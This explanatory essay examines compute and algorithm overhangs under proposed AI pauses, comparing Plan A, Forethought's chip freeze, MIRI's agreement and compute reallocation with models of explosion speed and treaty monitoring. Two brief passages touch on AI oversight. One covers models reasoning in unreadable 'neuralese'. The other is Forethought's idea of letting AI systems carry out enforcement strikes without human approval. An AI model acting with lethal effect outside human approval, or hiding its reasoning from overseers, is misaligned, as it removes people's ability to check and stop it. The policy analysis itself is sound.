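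According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to that essay, Leicht counted a minimal compute overhang among the reasons to think AI development was going fairly well. This is reasonable if it means few chips sit idle. But by the estimate given earlier, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supported about nine times as much training as its final runs used. If a cap kept those runs at the same size for two years while OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing fourfold a year, the chips could support about 144 times as much training as the runs used.

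Leicht doesn't expect the stock to keep growing like that. In a comment on the reply, Leicht predicted that a pause would badly hurt AI companies and the market for data centres, and that some of their compute would go to other uses. But companies and governments would still want advanced AI and would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that inspectors would struggle to detect. Leicht thought these designs would depend less on a complex international supply chain for chips. On this view, the main danger after a pause is a new method that needs little compute, and a large stock of chips matters less.

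Overhang can multiply the acceleration from AI systems taking over research from people, although *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that overhang matters little compared with that acceleration. In the formula for research bottlenecks given earlier, the maximum pace of research is proportional to the compute available for experiments. If that compute grew 16-fold during a pause and automated research began afterward, the maximum pace would be 16 times higher than at the start of the pause.

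Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, mentions overhangs only briefly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), as one of the ways restraint could backfire. The worry is that stored-up progress might harm a civilisation that had not adapted to it. Safety researchers could spend a pause preparing, but the public and most institutions would have no experience of the systems about to arrive.

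Carlsmith worries more about algorithmic progress during a pause. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a group with a tenth of a leading developer's compute could match that developer's frozen capability in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause reduces research and the compute available for experiments, but notes that automated research could speed up progress. Smaller groups could catch up while the pause was still in force, so even a permanent limit could gradually fail.

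Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes unchanged. A better system would apply new safety requirements at each stage of development. Developers then couldn't start using all their spare compute at once, and Stein-Perlman's condition that the pause ends suddenly would not hold.

By November, Leicht had become more favourable to slowing AI but still opposed stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers rules that let governments adjust the speed of development.

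Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. If China had kept working during the pause, the companies might have to move quickly, and they would then have a strong reason to use every chip that had accumulated.

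## Letting hardware or software grow during a slowdown

Chips or better algorithms can accumulate during a long slowdown, and anyone who breaks the agreement can use them. Proposals differ in which they allow to grow. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, lets the stock of chips grow and holds back algorithms. Forethought has suggested the opposite, and an agreement drafted at MIRI restricts both. A more modest proposal from November 2026 would not limit the number of chips but would change what AI companies use them for.

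### Plan A: more chips, fewer new algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which governments successfully slow AI down. The project recommends the policy in the scenario, called Plan A, but does not expect governments to adopt it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

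Summaries of the plan give different dates for the pause because the plan slows algorithmic progress and overall capability growth at different times. After the deal, an international body called the Consortium tries to ensure that most improvement comes from larger training runs, so AI keeps getting better for several years, mainly because there are more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic analysis of such deals, gives the later dates, with frontier development stopping in 2035 at the level of top human experts and restarting in 2040.

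The plan favours hardware partly because inspectors can count chips, while algorithms are information and hard to keep from spreading. It also makes all AI research public, so that each country can see what the others are doing, and it lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group would otherwise control the world's only superintelligent systems.

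Companies may still look for new algorithms, but they must publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. The algorithms it bans form a software overhang.

### The dry tinder argument

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire. The wood represents chips. If the fire gets in, it spreads much faster than it would have before the structures were built.

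The AI Futures Project expects the stock of compute to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at the faster rate come to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100-fold. Forethought adds a fourth year at that rate and six years at about 0.2, for a total of about 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, by 2040.

The project also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 (5²) times as fast as in 2030, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 (5⁴) times as fast and would take less than a day.

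These figures cover only the chips. A country that broke the deal could also adopt all the banned algorithms at once. Over the 2030s, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and know-how to attempt their own intelligence explosion. If a rival could have superintelligence within a week, each country would be tempted to break the deal first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one is hardly worse. But if the risk of extinction without the plan was 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the chips built up under Plan A could cause one. People who think compute bottlenecks are severe should therefore worry most about this argument.

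One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* did not expect current language models to cause an explosion in capability, because they learn deep new skills too slowly. The commenter still thought the chips were dangerous, because the language model business is paying for a huge stock of hardware that someone who discovers a better kind of AI could use. Another commenter replied that today's models may already be clever enough to design that better AI.

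### How research speed depends on compute

Gan uses a model in which capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the total stock of compute, x is the share used for research on capability, and φ(F) is how productive research is with models of capability F. The exponent ε describes how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles research speed.

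In this model, compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause. After a 24-month pause, there is 16 times as much compute (2⁴), and research at any given level of capability can go 4 times as fast (16^0.5).

The AI Futures Project's fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute implies a higher exponent of about 0.7 (log₁₀ 5). The difference in speed-up grows quickly as compute increases.

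| Growth in compute | Speed-up if ε is 0.5 | Speed-up if ε is 0.7 | Length of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 4-fold | 7-fold | 3 months, or 7 to 8 weeks |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 25-fold | 5 weeks, or 2 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | 100-fold | about 600-fold | 4 days, or 14 hours |

In the last column, the first figure is for an exponent of 0.5 and the second for 0.7.

Nobody has measured the exponent for automated AI research. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) guesses that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies an exponent close to 0.5. The ceiling in the earlier formula for research bottlenecks corresponds to an exponent of 1. Plan A looks risky at any of these values, since even at 0.5 an explosion that would have taken a year would take about five weeks by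 2033.

The estimate for 2040 is much weaker, because it assumes that four successive tenfold increases in compute all bring the same speed-up. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that some steps take a fixed time. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. If such steps make up a tenth of the work in a one-year explosion, speeding up everything else 25-fold would shorten the year to about 50 days, and speeding it up 600-fold would shorten it only to about 37. In that case, the second hundredfold increase in compute adds much less danger than the first.

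### How long a country would have to respond

A faster explosion also leaves less time to respond to a country that breaks the deal. In Gan's main example, a leading country starts six months ahead of a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11% of the gap between them each month. The follower learns less as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

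If both countries pause, their AI systems stay as they are but their stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that secretly resumed after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after 24 months would need only 5.7. After 24 months, the follower's own research could go four times as fast, but the catch-up time only halves, because the part of its progress that comes from learning from the leader doesn't speed up with compute.

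For an agreement to hold in the model, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unprofitable and cheap enough for both countries to accept. Let w be the number of months a country has to respond, and let m be the monthly rate at which monitoring would discover a secret programme. With the values Gan assigns to winning, cooperating and racing, deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than racing, and monitoring costs each country 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least

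0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time drops below this level after 18.9 months. From then on, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would leave the countries worse off than if they had no agreement.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
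| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to put into effect | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan had no evidence for the values assigned to each outcome and calls them illustrative. In the main example, the follower also has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks too, the date can fall to month 12.4. The model treats being overtaken as decisive, even though the leader, after restarting on schedule, would still reach the final level of capability first.

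Gan's example also assumes less danger from racing than the AI Futures Project does. In a version based on the project's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, an agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to resume would not deter anyone.

The more reliable result is that the time to respond shrinks as chips accumulate, even if neither country's AI improves. The 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last.

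Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, but its stock of chips grows more slowly in that period than Gan assumes. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the stock grows tenfold in five years, compared with about 20 months in Gan's example. The slower growth gives the plan more time, but Plan A also brings China and other countries closer to the United States in both compute and algorithms, which reduces that time. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

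### Whether countries would enforce the deal

Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter violations. Each country builds nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. In the scenario, the American data centres are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

If an explosion could finish within days, the other country would have only days to detect a violation and act. Forethought doubts that governments could do this reliably, but worries most that they would choose not to. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres in response, China would lose its own to retaliation. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep theirs. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would therefore discourage China from enforcing the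 agreement.

China would also end up further behind. By 2040 in the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each country keeps some chips in storage that the other can't threaten, and the United States has 80% of these and China 8%. Enforcing the deal would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it.

Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because the violator could rebuild them with its chip factories and robots. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy, so a government that enforced the deal by destroying them too would have to accept enormous losses on both sides.

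Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone could intervene.

### Freezing chips and improving software slowly

Forethought's alternative is an agreement to ban new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement broke down, developers would have only the chips that existed when it began.

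Slow progress in software would also leave less room for a later explosion. Ten years of threefold annual improvement would use up nearly five of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. Developers would make those gains gradually, with time to test each new system, and the same gains would no longer be available for a sudden jump. Plan A postpones most of these gains while building the chips that could exploit them.

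A freeze on hardware might also slow software more than its supporters intend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, so in its model slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. But the model excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so it can't show whether a freeze would prevent one.

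The main argument for Plan A's approach is that larger models may be easier to keep safe. Developers with plenty of chips can get more capability from very large models that reason in words people can read, while a fixed stock of chips gives them more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't read. Forethought considers this a serious drawback of its own proposal, but argues that people will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems anyway, and could start with help from less capable models whose reasoning is readable. That argument is convincing only if those models are capable enough to help.

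Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so a covert project could benefit from every advance the legal projects make. Forethought suggests improving security, designing algorithms to run well only on the legal projects' chips, and favoring methods that depend on scale, which would be of little use to a small covert project.

This preference would change which efficiency research is safest. A scale-dependent method is especially dangerous if large stocks of chips are ready to run it. But if legal projects already use all the large clusters and nobody may build more, the method mainly helps developers whom inspectors can watch. A method that saves compute at every scale also helps covert projects.

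Forethought leans towards starting with software because it thinks the choice would be easier to reverse. If neuralese systems proved unsafe, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If governments started with hardware and then found that they couldn't enforce the deal, they would have to persuade companies to destroy valuable data centres and factories.

Barnett gives a reason to think the opposite. Among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and losing track of existing chips as merely difficult. Governments can dismantle chips at great expense, but they can't withdraw an algorithm once it is widely known. Forethought's point about reversibility therefore holds only while the algorithms stay secret, and it seems unlikely that all the important ones would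 stay secret for a decade.

### Limiting chips and research together

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed an agreement that would restrain both hardware and software. The AI Futures Project calls it Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes Plan S as a complete and permanent pause, but the agreement Barnett outlines is less strict. It would ban training runs above a certain size but let people keep using existing AI systems and train smaller or narrow ones. Countries would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and send new chips only there. They would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or weakens the limit on training, and inspectors from other countries would check compliance.

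The agreement restricts research because better algorithms gradually make a limit on training compute useless. The limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are harmless. As algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the limit for monitored clusters. Eventually even clusters too small to monitor can train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card could train one, limits on compute would probably become impractical.

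If a dangerous model needs 100 times as much compute as the limit allows, better algorithms would close that gap in a little over four years if they improve threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and about 13 months at 60-fold. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Such restrictions may be practical for now, because few researchers can advance the frontier and a government would find it hard to recruit many of them unnoticed. They would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, so the agreement aims to stop development before that point.

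Under MIRI's agreement, a chip that answers customers' questions does little to advance AI. Plan A pauses frontier development only after automated AI researchers exist, so the same chip could run one. Inspectors under Plan A would therefore need to know what chips are being used for even when nobody is training a model.

| Design | Chips | Algorithms | What a breakdown could release |
|---|---|---|---|
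| Plan A | Grow about 10,000-fold by 2040 | Companies publish them, and the Consortium bans the dangerous ones | Many more chips and a stock of unused methods |
| Forethought's alternative | Stay at their starting number | Improve slowly, and developers use them | The existing chips with better software |
| MIRI's agreement | Can grow inside monitored data centres | Governments restrict research | Any added chips with mostly old methods |

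MIRI's agreement leaves the smallest software overhang. It may still leave a large hardware overhang, because tracking where new chips go doesn't by itself stop factories from making them. A government that wanted to shrink both would also have to limit chip production. The downside is that the world gets fewer benefits from AI, and safety researchers don't get more capable systems to study.

### Moving chips from research to customers

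The AI Futures Project sees Plan A and Plan S as goals for international talks, and has also proposed a step companies could take sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their chips and then use most of them for work other than capability research. In its example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety work and misuse monitoring also grow. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and they want governments to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

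The chips that serve customers under this plan would still be spare compute. A company that raised research's share of its compute from 15% back to 66% overnight would have 4.4 times as much compute for research. Its research would go about 2.1 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast with 0.7. That jump would be noticeable, but far smaller than the 25-fold jump that Forethought fears from Plan A in 2033.

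The ratio stays at 4.4 however long the cap lasts, because the cap is a share of a growing total. This also makes the cap much less restrictive over time. If a company's compute grows fourfold in a year, 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, so the company has nearly as much research compute as before the cap. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similarly weak effect. Halving a developer's research share, from 50% of its compute to 25%, lengthens the period from automated engineering to superhuman science only from 18 months to 22.1.

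Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a developer that had paused completely for a year could then follow its original path at full speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the other seven eighths to serve customers or do safety research, or it could move them to capability research as well and progress much faster.

A company would be reluctant to abandon customers by moving chips back to research, but it might do so if it thought a rival was about to reach superintelligence. OpenAI reassigned chips within a week in August 2026, as described earlier, which suggests that the technical obstacles are small. Serving more customers could also bring in money for more chips, which the company could later turn to research.

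The proposal's disclosures would at least make such a move visible. Dean and Larsen (2026), on the website for *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies publish every two weeks how they divide their compute, including the share that stands idle, and that an outside auditor check the figures. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%. The figures would also help a researcher who has found a more efficient method estimate how much compute rivals could suddenly put into it, which is now mostly guesswork.

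Chips that can be moved back to research would make a renewed race faster, though some people would see them as an advantage. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its research because it has about nine times China's AI compute. An American developer could match a Chinese rival's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If the rival sped up, the American developer could move those chips back to research.

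Raising a cap in steps would avoid most of the jump. Another way to slow research without building up a reserve of chips is to delay the use of new models. In late November 2026, Amodei proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A company that abandoned the rule could immediately use its newest models for research, but it would have held them back for only two or three months. The resulting jump would be much smaller than one from years of unused chips or banned algorithms, but the delay would also be much shorter.
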